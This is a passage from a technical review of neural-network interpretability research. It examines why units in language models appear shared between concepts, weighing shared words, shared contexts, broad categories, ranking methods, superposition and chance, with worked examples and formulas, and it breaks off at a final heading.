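| KDE4 (translation) | CoQA (question answering) | 30.25% | −16% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | KDE4 (translation) | 29.75% | −92% |

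With an overlap of about 30%, training on one dataset could triple performance on another or nearly eliminate it. Among dissimilar tasks, though, pairs with more overlap tended to lose more performance, with a correlation of 0.5 in GPT-2 Small.

Li and colleagues then froze the components that two dissimilar tasks shared and fine-tuned the rest of the model on one of them. In all nine combinations they report, performance on the other task was 2% to 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning. This supports the claim that changes to shared components cause part of the damage. But freezing any large part of a model limits how much training can change it, so a fairer comparison would freeze the same number of unshared components. A shared component can also be an entire MLP, as in the circuits for made-up concepts, so these results are weak evidence about individual units.

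Smaller networks allow more direct control. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, taught people and small linear networks where six plants grow on a circular dial in summer and in winter. Every plant's winter position was the same angle from its summer position, for example 120 degrees. The people and networks then learned the positions of six new plants, for which the angle was either the same or shifted by 30 or 180 degrees, and finally returned to the original plants.

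With a shift of 30 degrees, the networks learned the new plants quickly but afterwards applied the new angle to the old plants too. With a shift of 180 degrees, they did badly on the new task at first but retained the old one. Holton and colleagues found that the networks represented the similar tasks along largely the same directions and the opposite tasks along separate ones. When tasks come in sequence, sharing can therefore help with the new task while damaging the old one. People showed a milder version of this pattern.

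The researchers could also change the amount of sharing without changing the tasks, by varying the size of the initial weights. Networks that start from small weights tend to develop common representations, while those that start from large weights keep the plants more separate. The networks that started from small weights transferred better but forgot more than the others. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* reports a related pattern, in which networks learned faster from two tasks with identical dimensions and similar structure, but the tasks interfered when their dimensions were only similar.

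Korte, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?*, used the plant task to test the effect of physically separating hidden units. One kind of network used a single group of hidden units for all the plants. The other had one group for the old plants and another for the new, with a common readout. Separate groups kept interference low in every condition, although transfer was also fairly low. The single group had much more interference, especially with the 30-degree shift and the smallest starting weights. With large starting weights, separating the groups made little difference because the tasks already had enough room to stay separate. Korte and colleagues point out that, besides affecting sharing, starting weights may also change how training itself proceeds.

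The strength of a representation also matters. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on a series of artificial tasks built from known features. They defined a feature's strength as the length of its vector in the hidden layer. To calculate its overlap with the other features, they measured how far each of the other vectors extends along the feature's direction, squared these lengths and added them up. For example, another vector of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees adds 0.25.

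Features with weak vectors and high overlap lost the most strength during later training, while strong features often survived despite high overlap. A concept that a model has learned well may therefore survive overlap that would erase a newly learned one. Loss of vector strength is an indirect measure of forgetting, though, since a vector can shrink without the network making more mistakes.

In bilingual language models, one language can both help and hinder another through the same part of the network. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained each GPT-2 model on one of 15 first languages and introduced English at different points in training. The languages ranged from German, the closest to English in grammar, to Japanese, the most distant. The researchers removed sentences that mixed languages to reduce the influence of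 stray English in the first-language text on the results.

Issam and colleagues then tested whether the models preferred grammatical English sentences to ungrammatical ones, with and without a translation into the first language placed in front. The more similar the first language was to English, the more the units for English grammar overlapped across languages. Similar languages tended to help, while distant ones interfered. When they disabled selected units, attention units in the late layers turned out to carry both the help and the interference, while MLP units carried neither.

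Choosing which units to fine-tune by the language they respond to doesn't seem to be enough to improve transfer between languages. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) reports fine-tuning units specific to one language in Llama 3.1 to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the Vietnamese version of the task was 80.2% after fine-tuning the English units and 80.1% after fine-tuning the Vietnamese ones. Randomly chosen MLP units gave similar results. The fine-tuning also adjusted the attention layers, which may have been enough for the task whichever MLP units the researchers chose.

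## Shared words, shared contexts and broad categories as explanations for shared units

Overlap may predict transfer poorly partly because many shared units don't represent both concepts. A unit can rank high for chairs and for tables because the same words occur in both groups of test sentences, because both groups describe dining rooms, or because the unit detects furniture in general. In each case the unit detects only one thing, and it looks shared because of how researchers chose the sentences or defined the concepts.

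### Shared words

If units respond to the form of a word, two meanings of one word should overlap strongly and synonyms should overlap little. Ait Hou and Hwa tested this on 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people labeled the WordNet senses of words. They compared pairs of sentences in which the target words were the same or different, and so were the meanings. For the factory sense of "plant", the four conditions would look like this:

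| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | plant (factory), plant (factory) | plant (factory), plant (flower) |
| Different word | plant (factory), works (factory) | plant (factory), letter |

They recorded MLP unit activations at the target word and calculated the cosine similarity between the two sentences of each pair. In all nine models, which had 110 million to 70 billion weights, a word used in two different senses produced more similar activations than two synonyms. In LLaMA-2-70B, the similarity averaged over all layers was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for synonyms. This result also held in GPT-2 when they compared which units were active instead of how strongly.

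To summarize the effect, Ait Hou and Hwa divide this gap by the full range between the two extreme conditions:

R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

If a shared word adds L to the similarity and a shared meaning adds S, R equals (L − S)/(L + S). The R of 0.45 in LLaMA-2-70B therefore means that word form contributes 72.5% of the range, not 45%, and meaning contributes 27.5%. These shares are rough because the two effects don't add up exactly. The interaction between them is below 0.04 in every model, but the whole gap in LLaMA-2-70B is only 0.041.

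Much of the effect probably comes straight from the input. When two sentences contain the same target word, the model starts from the same vector for that word. R is between 0.71 and 0.89 for these input vectors alone. In GPT-2, it is slightly higher in the first MLP layer than in the input (0.74 against 0.71), then falls to 0.29 in the last. So most of the word signal seems to come from the input and gradually weaken through the model, although it never disappears.

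Ait Hou and Hwa also studied single units, calling a unit sense-blind if its average activations for two senses of a word differ by less than half a standard deviation, and sense-selective if they differ by more than two standard deviations. Fewer than 1% of the units in any layer of GPT-2 were sense-selective. Of the units that responded most reliably and specifically to one word, 67.3% were sense-blind. Disabling units selective for one sense made GPT-2 worse at predicting sentences with that sense and had less effect on sentences with the other, whereas disabling sense-blind units hardly affected either.

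The same problem affects sparse autoencoders. Between 18% and 36% of the features active for an ambiguous word responded about equally to both senses, and a dictionary four times as large made little difference in GPT-2.

Filtering out sense-blind units brought modest benefits. A classifier distinguishing the senses of 20 nouns was 89.8% accurate with the most sense-selective quarter of GPT-2's units, 88.3% with all units and 83.6% with sense-blind ones. Ait Hou and Hwa also used ROME, a method that changes MLP weights to rewrite a single association, to alter what the model predicts for one sense of a word. Restricting the edit to sense-selective units raised the score for leaving the other sense unaffected from 0.519 to 0.540, an improvement unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002).

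Word form also explains only part of what researchers call polysemanticity. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected for it, 6.5% of the units flagged as polysemantic in GPT-2's layer 6 lost that label, as did an average of 10.4% across all layers. They regard these figures as lower bounds because they corrected for only the 50 strongest word detectors per word. They also report that 57% of the input pairs that activated flagged units shared a word form, but this figure comes from a dataset of ambiguous words.

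The finding applies to only a small part of the 2020 results. Of the 40 partners that Suau and colleagues list, six involve the same word as the sense they are paired with. The lists also suggest the opposite order, in which a sense overlaps more with a related word than with another sense of its own word. By the same reasoning as for "chair", the two senses of "phone" overlap by at most 0.297, while the device sense and "subscriber" overlap by 0.423. The two senses of "suspension" overlap by at most 0.380, while the mixture sense and "solution" overlap by 0.492.

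The methods probably account for this difference. Ait Hou and Hwa measured each unit's activation at the ambiguous word, while Suau and colleagues took its highest activation anywhere in the sentence, so any other word could raise the unit's score. Also, "phone" and "subscriber" tend to occur in the same sentences, though they aren't synonyms.

### Shared contexts

Sentences about chairs often mention tables, so a unit that detects the word "table" can look like a chair detector. Suppose a unit responds only to "table", which occurs in 300 of 1,000 sentences about chairs and in 20 of 1,000 other sentences. If we rank all 2,000 sentences by the unit's activation, these 320 come first and the rest follow in random order.

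Precision in the top group is about 300/320, or 0.94. The remaining list has 700 positive and 980 negative sentences, so each further positive sentence takes up 2.4 places on average. After k of them, the precision is

(300 + k)/(320 + 2.4k)

which falls from 0.94 to 0.50 and averages about 0.60. The unit's AP for "chair" is therefore 0.3 × 0.94 + 0.7 × 0.60, or about 0.70, against a chance level of 0.50. It would be 0.57 if only 10% of the chair sentences mentioned a table, and 0.84 if 60% did.

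This unit doesn't respond to chairs, yet it could count as shared between chairs and tables. In the 2020 study, it would have to score higher than 99% of the model's units to enter the top set for "chair". It could also pass a fixed cut-off. With 400 positive and 1,000 negative sentences, as in the Pythia study by Fedzechkina and colleagues, the same rates give an AP of 0.53, above the study's loosest cut-off of 0.5.

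The sentences in the 2020 study are especially prone to this problem because of how their source was made. Scarlini, Pasini and Navigli (2019), in *Just “OneSeC” for Producing Multilingual Sense-Annotated Data*, assumed that a word keeps one meaning throughout a Wikipedia category. For each word and category, they collected the words that appear around the target and chose the sense whose list of typical words matched them best. For example, they labeled "spring" in the category for mechanics as the metal device because words like "force" and "gravity" appear nearby.

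They then took the most sentences from the best-matching categories. The category ranked j gets a share proportional to 1/j, so the first of ten categories supplies 34% of a sense's sentences. The labels are good enough to be useful, since a program trained on them to identify noun senses scored 69.0, compared with 70.4 when trained on SemCor's human labels. But the method finds the right sense by selecting typical contexts, and in an overlap study, context should not influence the result.

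Suau and colleagues chose the negative sentences at random from those collected for other words, which sharpened the contrast. The positive sentences come from categories with related topics, while the negative ones come from all over Wikipedia, so a unit that detects the topic can separate them without recognizing the concept.

If shared contexts cause the overlap, it should be high for things that occur together, even very different ones. Some of the 2020 results fit this prediction. The best partner for the phone as a device is "subscriber", the chair's partners include "cup" and "floor", and "suspension" as an interruption is paired with "season". Tables and beds are weaker evidence, because they resemble chairs and also appear in the same rooms.

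Shared context can distort the test, but it may also shape the units themselves. Language models learn what words mean from the words around them, so if chairs and tables appear together in the training text, the model may well develop units that represent both. Such a unit can have the same AP for "chair" as the "table" detector, but removing every sentence that mentions a table would distinguish them. The "table" detector's AP would fall to about 0.42, the chance level for the remaining 700 positive and 980 negative sentences, while the AP of a unit that really responds to chairs would stay above that level.

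Removing one word may not be enough, since other words, such as "dining" and "lamp", can also reveal the context. Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) went further in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, which studied convolutional networks, an older type of network, trained for translation and text classification. They took the sentences that most activated a unit, split them into words and phrases, and repeated each word or phrase until it was as long as an average sentence. If a unit responds to "table table table" but not to "chair chair chair", it evidently doesn't detect chairs. The test removes context and differences in length, although a language model may respond to the repetition itself.

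*Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses the AP ranking but takes each unit's value at the last token instead of its highest value in the sentence. This removes the advantage of longer sentences, but a unit can still respond to a table mentioned at the start, because attention can carry information from the whole sentence to the last token.

### Broad categories

A broad unit ranks high for many concepts because those concepts have something in common. In one network, Na and colleagues found a unit that responded to "legal", "law" and "legislative", and another that responded to "should", "would", "not" and "can". The legal unit could be in the top sets for courts, judges and contracts. The second unit could rank high for any concept whose sentences come from political debates. Na and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found units for text length and for sentiment.

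A feature that Ait Hou and Hwa found in a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 may be a similar case. It responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. They interpret it as encoding word form. But a feature that responds to so many words can hardly identify any particular one, so it may track some more general property of the text.

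Units that detect a broad category should recur across a whole group of concepts, but pairwise scores can't show this. Suppose that "chair", "table" and "bed" each have a top set of 100 units and that each pair shares 40, so all three scores are 0.25. The same 40 units could be in all three sets, as expected if they detect furniture. Or each pair could share a different 40, with no unit in all three sets. An overlap study should therefore also report how many top sets each unit appears in.

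This count provides a better baseline for unrelated concepts. If unit i is in the top set for a fraction pᵢ of all concepts, two independently chosen concepts share about Σpᵢ² units. In RoBERTa-Large, this is 22 if all units appear in top sets equally often. But if 2,000 units are each in half of all top sets, and the remaining places are spread evenly over the other units, the expected number rises to about 507 and the score for unrelated concepts rises from 0.005 to 0.13.

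Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of MLP units that work together. For each of ten million prompts, they listed the five units per layer that most influenced the predicted next token. Here too, some units often appeared in the same lists simply because each appeared in so many. They therefore connected two units only if the pair appeared together far more often than expected from their separate frequencies. They also removed 17 units that ranked among the most important for over 20% of prompts.

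To test how much popularity alone could explain, they randomly swapped units between groups, keeping each group's size and layers and each unit's frequency. In one experiment, the real groups passed tests of causal influence on 9.94% of prompts, and the shuffled groups on 2.91%. A baseline that did not control for popularity would have exaggerated the real groups' advantage.

Correcting for popularity removes units that respond to sentence length or style, but it doesn't remove a unit that responds to furniture, because that unit belongs to only a few of the 1,641 concepts. Detecting a furniture unit requires negative sentences about other furniture.

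A unit's role may be unrelated to the concepts it detects. A language model classified the functions of the groups that Shilov and colleagues found. Only 9.0% promoted the vocabulary of a topic such as football or abstract algebra, while 42.3% completed common phrases and another 19.5% mainly suppressed particular words. The automatic labels may be inaccurate, but they suggest another way for unrelated concepts to share units. A unit that helps the model write "each other" could rank high for both "farmer" and "colleague" if the sentences for both concepts often describe cooperation.

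### Rankings that disagree

Even with the same sentences, the units that two concepts share depend on how researchers rank the units. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) compared three ranking methods, mainly in a multilingual version of BERT with 768 units per layer. The first method trains a linear classifier to recognize a property, such as singular or plural, and ranks units by the size of their weights. The second, the Gaussian method, adds units one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves a classifier based on bell-shaped distributions. The third, Probeless, trains no classifier and ranks units by how much their average activation differs between, for example, singular and plural words.

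In layer 7, Probeless's top 100 units for grammatical number in Spanish and in French had 70 units in common, compared with 13 expected by chance. The Gaussian ranking of the same model rarely showed such agreement between languages, so a claim about sharing could depend entirely on the choice of method. Redundant units may be one reason for the difference. If two units carry the same information, the Gaussian method gains little from selecting both, so it may select one for Spanish and the other for French.

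Probeless and AP can also rank units differently. Suppose one unit averages 10 on plural words and 8 on singular ones, with a standard deviation of 5, while another averages 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Probeless ranks the first unit higher because its averages differ by 2 rather than 1, but AP ranks the second higher because its values separate the two groups almost perfectly.

Antverg and Belinkov warn against judging a ranking of units by how well a classifier performs with the top ones. In some cases, a strong classifier with randomly chosen units did better than a weaker one with its own top-ranked units. High accuracy may therefore reflect a good classifier rather than a good ranking.

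They also found that the units which best reveal a property aren't always the ones the model uses. They shifted selected units from their average value for one grammatical gender towards the average for the other, and checked whether the predicted word changed gender but otherwise stayed the same. Shifting 50 units chosen by the Probeless ranking in layer 2 changed only the gender of 37% of Spanish words, and caused other errors in about 12%. Setting the same units to zero had almost no effect. Probeless usually produced more of the intended changes than the other rankings, but classifiers were worse at predicting the property from the units it chose.

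*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to six rankings, again without AP. For parts of speech in BERT, the top units under Probeless and one type of linear classifier overlapped by up to 66%. Another type of linear classifier shared at most 29% of its top units with any other method, and the Gaussian ranking agreed little with the rest. Randomly chosen units overlapped with the rankings by less than 3%.

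Fan and colleagues propose trusting units that several methods select. Agreement makes it less likely that a result is a quirk of one method, but it doesn't rule out a problem with the sentences. If chair sentences mention tables far more often than the other sentences do, several methods may well select a unit that detects "table" as a unit for "chair". Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods can distort the consensus and warn that one of their six methods may favor units that are highly active regardless of the concept.

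The experiment by Shilov and colleagues gives another reason to distrust activation alone. Groups found by combining activation with its influence on the prediction covered 9.94% of prompts. Groups based only on activation covered between 2.53% and 2.74%, slightly less than the shuffled groups. The result doesn't directly apply to AP, because AP compares activations with concept labels and the experiment's scores did not.

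Disabling the top units for one concept also harmed other concepts under all three rankings compared in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025). This would happen if the units were polysemantic, but also if they responded to broad categories that include several concepts.

### Controls for an overlap study

Matched contexts provide the most direct control. Researchers can write sentences such as "She carried the chair upstairs" and replace only the noun to produce the negative ones. The table shows how four kinds of unit should score for "chair" with different negative sentences. The first column uses ordinary sentences on both sides, and the others use matched ones:

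| What the unit detects | Random negatives | Matched, with "ladder" | Matched, with "wardrobe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "table" | above chance | chance | chance |
| Household scenes | above chance | chance | chance |
| Furniture | above chance | above chance | chance |
| Chairs and tables only | above chance | above chance | above chance |

A detector of the word "chair" would give the same results as the last row, but it would fail the corresponding test for "table". The sentences for chairs and tables should also share no content words, so that a unit that responds to "upstairs" can't enter both top sets. To separate meaning from word form, researchers could rank the units on "chair" and "table" and then test them on "stool" and "desk".

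Ait Hou and Hwa tried removing word form from the activations instead. They subtracted the average activations for 62 words from those for their synonyms and found the main directions of these differences. Removing 20 directions from GPT-2's 3,072-dimensional MLP activations reduced the gap between the same-word and same-meaning conditions from 0.119 to 0.047. Removing 50 reversed the gap but also lowered the similarity of synonyms by 0.116, so it probably removed part of the meaning too.

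An untrained copy of the network shows how much overlap the sentences produce without any learning. It can reveal overlap caused by shared words, as it did in the BLOOM study, but it is less likely to reveal overlap caused by shared topics. Random weights don't encode the relation between "tablecloth" and "dining", while a trained network may have a unit that responds to both. Subtracting the untrained network's score therefore doesn't remove all of the effect of context.

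Any test that disables shared units should disable them in groups, because disabling them one at a time can make each one look unimportant. Shilov and colleagues found six units that together make Llama-3.1-8B continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. With the other MLP units in the same layers disabled, disabling any one of the six barely changed the predictions, but disabling all six changed them drastically.

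Unrelated pairs give a baseline score if their words are about as common and their sentences about as long as those of the related pairs. The choice of pairs should also separate similarity from context. For example, knives and butter differ but often appear together, while swords and scalpels are both blades but rarely appear together. If knives and butter overlap more than swords and scalpels, context matters more than similarity. The randomly regrouped concepts in the Pythia study don't test this, because cats appear in texts with dogs more often than with jackets.

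## Superposition and chance as explanations for shared units

Better-chosen input sentences can expose units that only look shared, but unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1 really does respond to both cat faces and car fronts. Superposition could produce such a unit because the network has more features to represent than dimensions. It could also arise by chance, if the two features happened to start out on the same unit. Neither explanation requires the concepts to be related or learned together.

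### Two rare features in one dimension

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a toy model that compresses a list of n features into m dimensions and then tries to reconstruct the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The input x has one number per feature. Column i of W is the direction Wᵢ of feature i, and the model uses the same direction to write the feature into the hidden layer and to read it out again. Each feature is absent (zero) with probability S, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the average of

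Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, a weight that the researchers choose.

Suppose only feature i is present, with strength 1, and the constants b are zero. The loss on this input is

Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term falls as the model represents feature i more fully. The second is the cost of interference, which makes absent features look present. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so interference costs nothing here if the directions point away from each other. Without ReLU, negative interference would cost as much as positive, and Elhage and colleagues show that representing more features than dimensions would never pay.

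Negative interference does cause errors when both features are present, because each reduces the other's output. But if both features are rare, this seldom happens. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, work through the smallest case: two features, A and B, in one dimension. Each is either present or absent, independently of the other. The model gives A the direction 1 and B the direction −1. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, 10,000 inputs divide up as follows:

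| Features present | Number of inputs | Hidden value | Output for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9,801 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A | 99 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| Only B | 99 | −1 | 0, 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 |

The model makes two errors, both on the single input that contains both features. If it used the dimension for A alone and always treated B as absent, it would make 100 errors. In general, the expected number of errors per input is 2p² when the two features are stored in opposite directions and p when only one is stored, where p is the probability of each feature. Storing both is better whenever p is below one half.

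How much of each feature's variance can be recovered also depends on the decoder. The best linear decoder recovers only half, however rare the features are. With ReLU, the recovered share approaches 100% as the features become rarer.

Elhage and colleagues found the same effect of rarity in trained models with five features and two dimensions. When the features were always present, the model represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. In other experiments, they varied one feature's importance and found abrupt transitions between dropping it, storing it in superposition and giving it a dimension of its own.

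### Which features end up together

The result depends on how often the features co-occur, and independence is only a special case. Suppose A and B are each present in 100 of 10,000 inputs, and both are present in q of them. If the model gives them opposite directions, the total squared error is 2q. The model could also give both features the same direction, with length 0.71. It then reconstructs both correctly when both are present, but when only one is present it outputs 0.5 for each, a squared error of 0.5. Only one is present in 2(100 − q) inputs, so the total squared error is 100 − q.

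| Inputs with both features | Error if only A is stored | Error with opposite directions | Error with the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 (independent) | 100 | 2 | 99 |
| 20 | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 90 | 100 | 180 | 10 |

Two features, A and B, that never occur together can share a dimension without loss by pointing in opposite directions. This remains the best choice as long as B is present in less than a third of the inputs that contain A. Above a third, merging them into one direction is better, although this loses the information about which feature is present.

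If there is enough room, keeping correlated features at right angles works better. When Elhage and colleagues trained models on two pairs of correlated features in two dimensions, the models put the members of each pair at right angles, so each feature had to share its axis with a member of the other pair. In their example of an image classifier, "fur" and "ears" would be at right angles, while "fur" might share an axis with "windows". The same happened in a larger model with two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions. The directions within each set were almost at right angles, and the interference was between the sets.

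This is the opposite of what co-learning predicts, because the model keeps related features apart and lets unrelated ones overlap. But it holds only when the model has enough dimensions. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, the members of each pair ended up side by side. When the features were present more often, the pairs began to merge. The model then represented a pair by its principal component, the direction (A + B)/√2, and discarded the difference between A and B.

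The overlap score is better at detecting merged features than opposite ones. Suppose the single dimension in the example is a unit. If A raises its activation and B lowers it, the unit can rank high for A but not for B. If both features raise it, it can rank high for both. Low overlap between unrelated concepts therefore doesn't rule out superposition, because the 2020 method could miss the kind of sharing that superposition predicts for features that rarely occur together. The method could still detect the merging predicted for features that often occur together.

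The score would detect more of the sharing after the ReLU in an MLP. Activations there can't be negative, so two features that share a unit must both raise its activation, and the network has to use other units to tell them apart.

### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, describe superposition as the division of a limited budget. They define the capacity of a feature as

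Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. A direction at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. Two opposite directions of equal length have 1/2 each, and three directions 120 degrees apart have 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 2/3. The capacities of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions.

If training finds the best solution, capacity goes wherever it reduces the loss most. For features that share dimensions, a little more capacity must reduce the loss by the same amount whichever feature receives it, since otherwise the model could improve by moving capacity from one to another. A feature gets a full dimension if, even at a capacity of 1, more capacity would reduce the loss more for it than for the others. The model drops a feature if even the first bit of capacity would reduce the loss more elsewhere.

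Scherlis and colleagues calculated the exact allocation for a network that has to compute Σvᵢxᵢ² with too few units. Here vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The result depends on the kurtosis k, the average of xᵢ⁴, which is high if a feature is usually near zero but occasionally large. A feature that is zero except in a fraction p of inputs, where it takes one of two opposite values, has a kurtosis of 1/p. For k above 3, the best capacity is

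Cᵢ = (k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)λ) − 2/(k − 3)

with values below 0 replaced by 0 and values above 1 by 1. The number λ is the same for all features and makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions.

For example, a layer with two dimensions might have four features to represent, with importances of 2, 0.625, 0.625 and 0.2. If each is present in one input out of nine, k is 9, λ is 1 and the capacities are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The most important feature gets its own dimension, the two in the middle share the other, and the model drops the last. If k were 3 or less, every feature would get either a full dimension or nothing.

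In this account, whether a feature shares a dimension depends on its importance and rarity, not its meaning. This complicates tests of joint acquisition. A network may learn two unrelated features at about the same time simply because they are equally useful, as in the networks that Huang and colleagues studied. If both features are moderately important, they could also share units, although the timing and the sharing did not cause each other.

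A shortage of dimensions also explains less overlap than one might expect. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound for d directions of length 1 in m dimensions:

Σ(wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ d(d − m)/m

where the sum counts each pair of different features twice. With 1,000 features and 500 dimensions, the total is at least 1,000, or 1 per feature. If this is spread evenly over the other 999 features, the cosine between any two directions is only about 0.03. So the shortage forces the network to share dimensions, but doesn't force any particular pair to share much. Something else has to explain why "chair" and "table" have 63% of their top units in common.

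The toy models concentrate interference in different ways. Elhage and colleagues mostly found small groups of features, such as pairs and triangles, while the model that Scherlis and colleagues analyzed puts all the sharing features in one large group.

### Correlations in real text

The toy features of 2022 were either independent or correlated within a few artificial sets. Words in real text have much richer correlations, which change the prediction considerably. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same type of model on Wikipedia passages. Each input used a zero or one for each of 10,000 common words to record whether it appeared in a 20-line passage. Each word was a feature, so the researchers knew exactly what the model had to represent.

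The model's output for word i is

ReLU(|wᵢ|²fᵢ + Σ(wᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

where fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and the sum runs over the other words. In the earlier toy models, this sum was mostly noise. But if the other words tend to appear together with word i, it becomes evidence that word i is present.

Suppose "Beatles" adds 0.2 to the output for "Beatles", "Lennon", "McCartney" and "album" each add 0.3 to that same output, and the constant is −0.3. When "Beatles" appears alone, the sum is 0.2 − 0.3, which ReLU turns into 0, so the model misses it. When all four words appear, the output is 0.8. When "album" appears alone, the output is 0, so the model doesn't falsely detect "Beatles".

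The trained model behaved much like this. It recovered more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and the band members' surnames in real passages, but almost none when it received those words alone. In 81% of the passages with "Beatles", the other words improved the model's reconstruction of it. Similarly, "December" contributed to the output for "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months nearly canceled out when added together.

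With 200 hidden dimensions, words of the same kind, such as verbs or sports terms, formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Filtering out interference requires each word's direction to have a length of about 1, so the squared weights add up to about the number of words represented. If the model relies on correlations instead, the sum can be as low as the number of dimensions. Weight decay therefore favors clusters even when the model has more dimensions, and language models are often trained with it.

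Both mechanisms can operate in one model. With 800 dimensions and a threshold of 50% of the variance, a linear decoder could recover 522 of the most frequent words, while only a nonlinear decoder could recover another 4,073.

With realistic correlations, superposition also predicts that features which often occur together have similar directions. The overlap between chairs and tables is therefore not evidence against superposition, as it would be if superposition only made unrelated features share units. The high scores for "market" and "economy" or "phone" and "subscriber" fit superposition as well as they fit co-learning.

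The two explanations may describe the same process. When the model relies on correlations, it represents the data by its main principal components. These are closely related to the modes that, in the theory by Saxe and colleagues, make related items share hidden patterns. A defender of co-learning could reasonably call the shared direction of "December" and "Christmas" an example of it. However, Prieto and colleagues examined the finished geometry and did not test when it formed or whether training on one word helped with another. The model is also far simpler than a language model, and its hidden layer has no activation function that would favor individual units.

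Related things don't always need to co-occur to have similar representations. In another experiment, Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the relative position of two US cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than others. The network still learned directions for the two coordinates. Keeping only those directions in the cities' representations lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%. The task requires the same calculation for every city, so the network represents cities by their coordinates, and nearby cities end up with similar representations because their coordinates are similar.

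### How chance puts two features on one unit

Even a network with plenty of units can end up with polysemantic ones. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity. An earlier report on the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism with a model much like the one by Elhage and colleagues. The newer model has n features and at least n hidden units, and each training input contains exactly one feature. The main addition is L1 regularization, a penalty of strength λ on the sum of the absolute activations.

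At first, every feature has small random weights to all the units. Two forces then act on each weight. The model needs to represent the feature, which makes every weight grow in proportion to its current size. The penalty shrinks every weight at the same fixed rate. Leaving out a constant factor, the size of the weight w from feature i to a unit changes at the rate

(1 − |Wᵢ|²)|w| − λ

Suppose λ is 0.01 and |Wᵢ|² is 0.95. A weight of 0.3 grows at a rate of 0.015 − 0.01 = 0.005, while a weight of 0.1 shrinks at a rate of 0.01 − 0.005 = 0.005. Weights above 0.2 grow and those below it shrink. This threshold rises as the smaller weights disappear, until only one weight is left. It is usually the one that was largest at the start, so the random initial weights mostly determine which unit will represent the feature.

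Two features can have their largest initial weight on the same unit. If both weights have the same sign, each feature makes the other look present, and the resulting errors shrink one or both weights until the unit stops representing at least one of the features. If the signs are opposite, the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. Nothing then pushes either feature off the unit, so it ends up representing both, as in the example with two features in one dimension, except that here other units may be unused.

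The number of such collisions is easy to estimate. Any two features have a probability of 1/m of starting on the same one of m units, and n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The expected number of colliding pairs is therefore

n(n − 1)/(2m)

With 1,000 features and 1,000 units, this gives 999,000/2,000, or about 500 pairs of features that share a unit. Although there are as many units as features and the features are unrelated in meaning, about 264 units start with two or more features and about 368 start with none. There are more pairs than shared units because three features on one unit count as three pairs.

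Adding units reduces collisions only slowly. With 10,000 units, about 50 pairs of features still collide, and the expected number falls below one only at about half a million units, which is half the square of the number of features. About half of the collisions have opposite signs, so with n features and m units, roughly n²/(4m) units should remain polysemantic. Lecomte and colleagues tested this with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units, and the results matched fairly well with the formula's predictions, which fall from 64 polysemantic units to 4 over that range.

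The L1 penalty is an important assumption because without it, the hidden layer in this model could be rotated freely, and it would mean little to say that two features share a unit. Language models are not usually trained with such a penalty. The 2024 paper shows that noise in the units can have a similar effect, and Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that nonlinear activation functions might too.

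Sharing a unit also never causes an error in training, because no input contains two features. A reader of the report predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the assumption that features never occur together matters, but considered it fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely do. The example with two features partly supports them. If each is present in 1% of inputs, sharing causes only two errors in 10,000. Experiments would be needed to show whether so few errors can separate two features during long training.

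### Comparing the predictions

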